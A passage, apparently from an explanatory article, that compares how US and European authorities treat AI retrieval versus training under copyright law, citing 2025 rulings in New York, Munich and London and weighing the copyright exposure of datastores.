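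American authorities have not treated retrieval more leniently than training. In a pre-publication report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office said that retrieval is less likely to be transformative, a quality that favours fair use, when the system summarises or abridges the retrieved works. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed news publishers to pursue a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied their articles too closely. European courts disagreed the same month about whether weights contain copies. A Munich court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, while the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy. A datastore removes that uncertainty, as it does for personal data, but under copyright law this may count against the operator, because the store undoubtedly contains copies.
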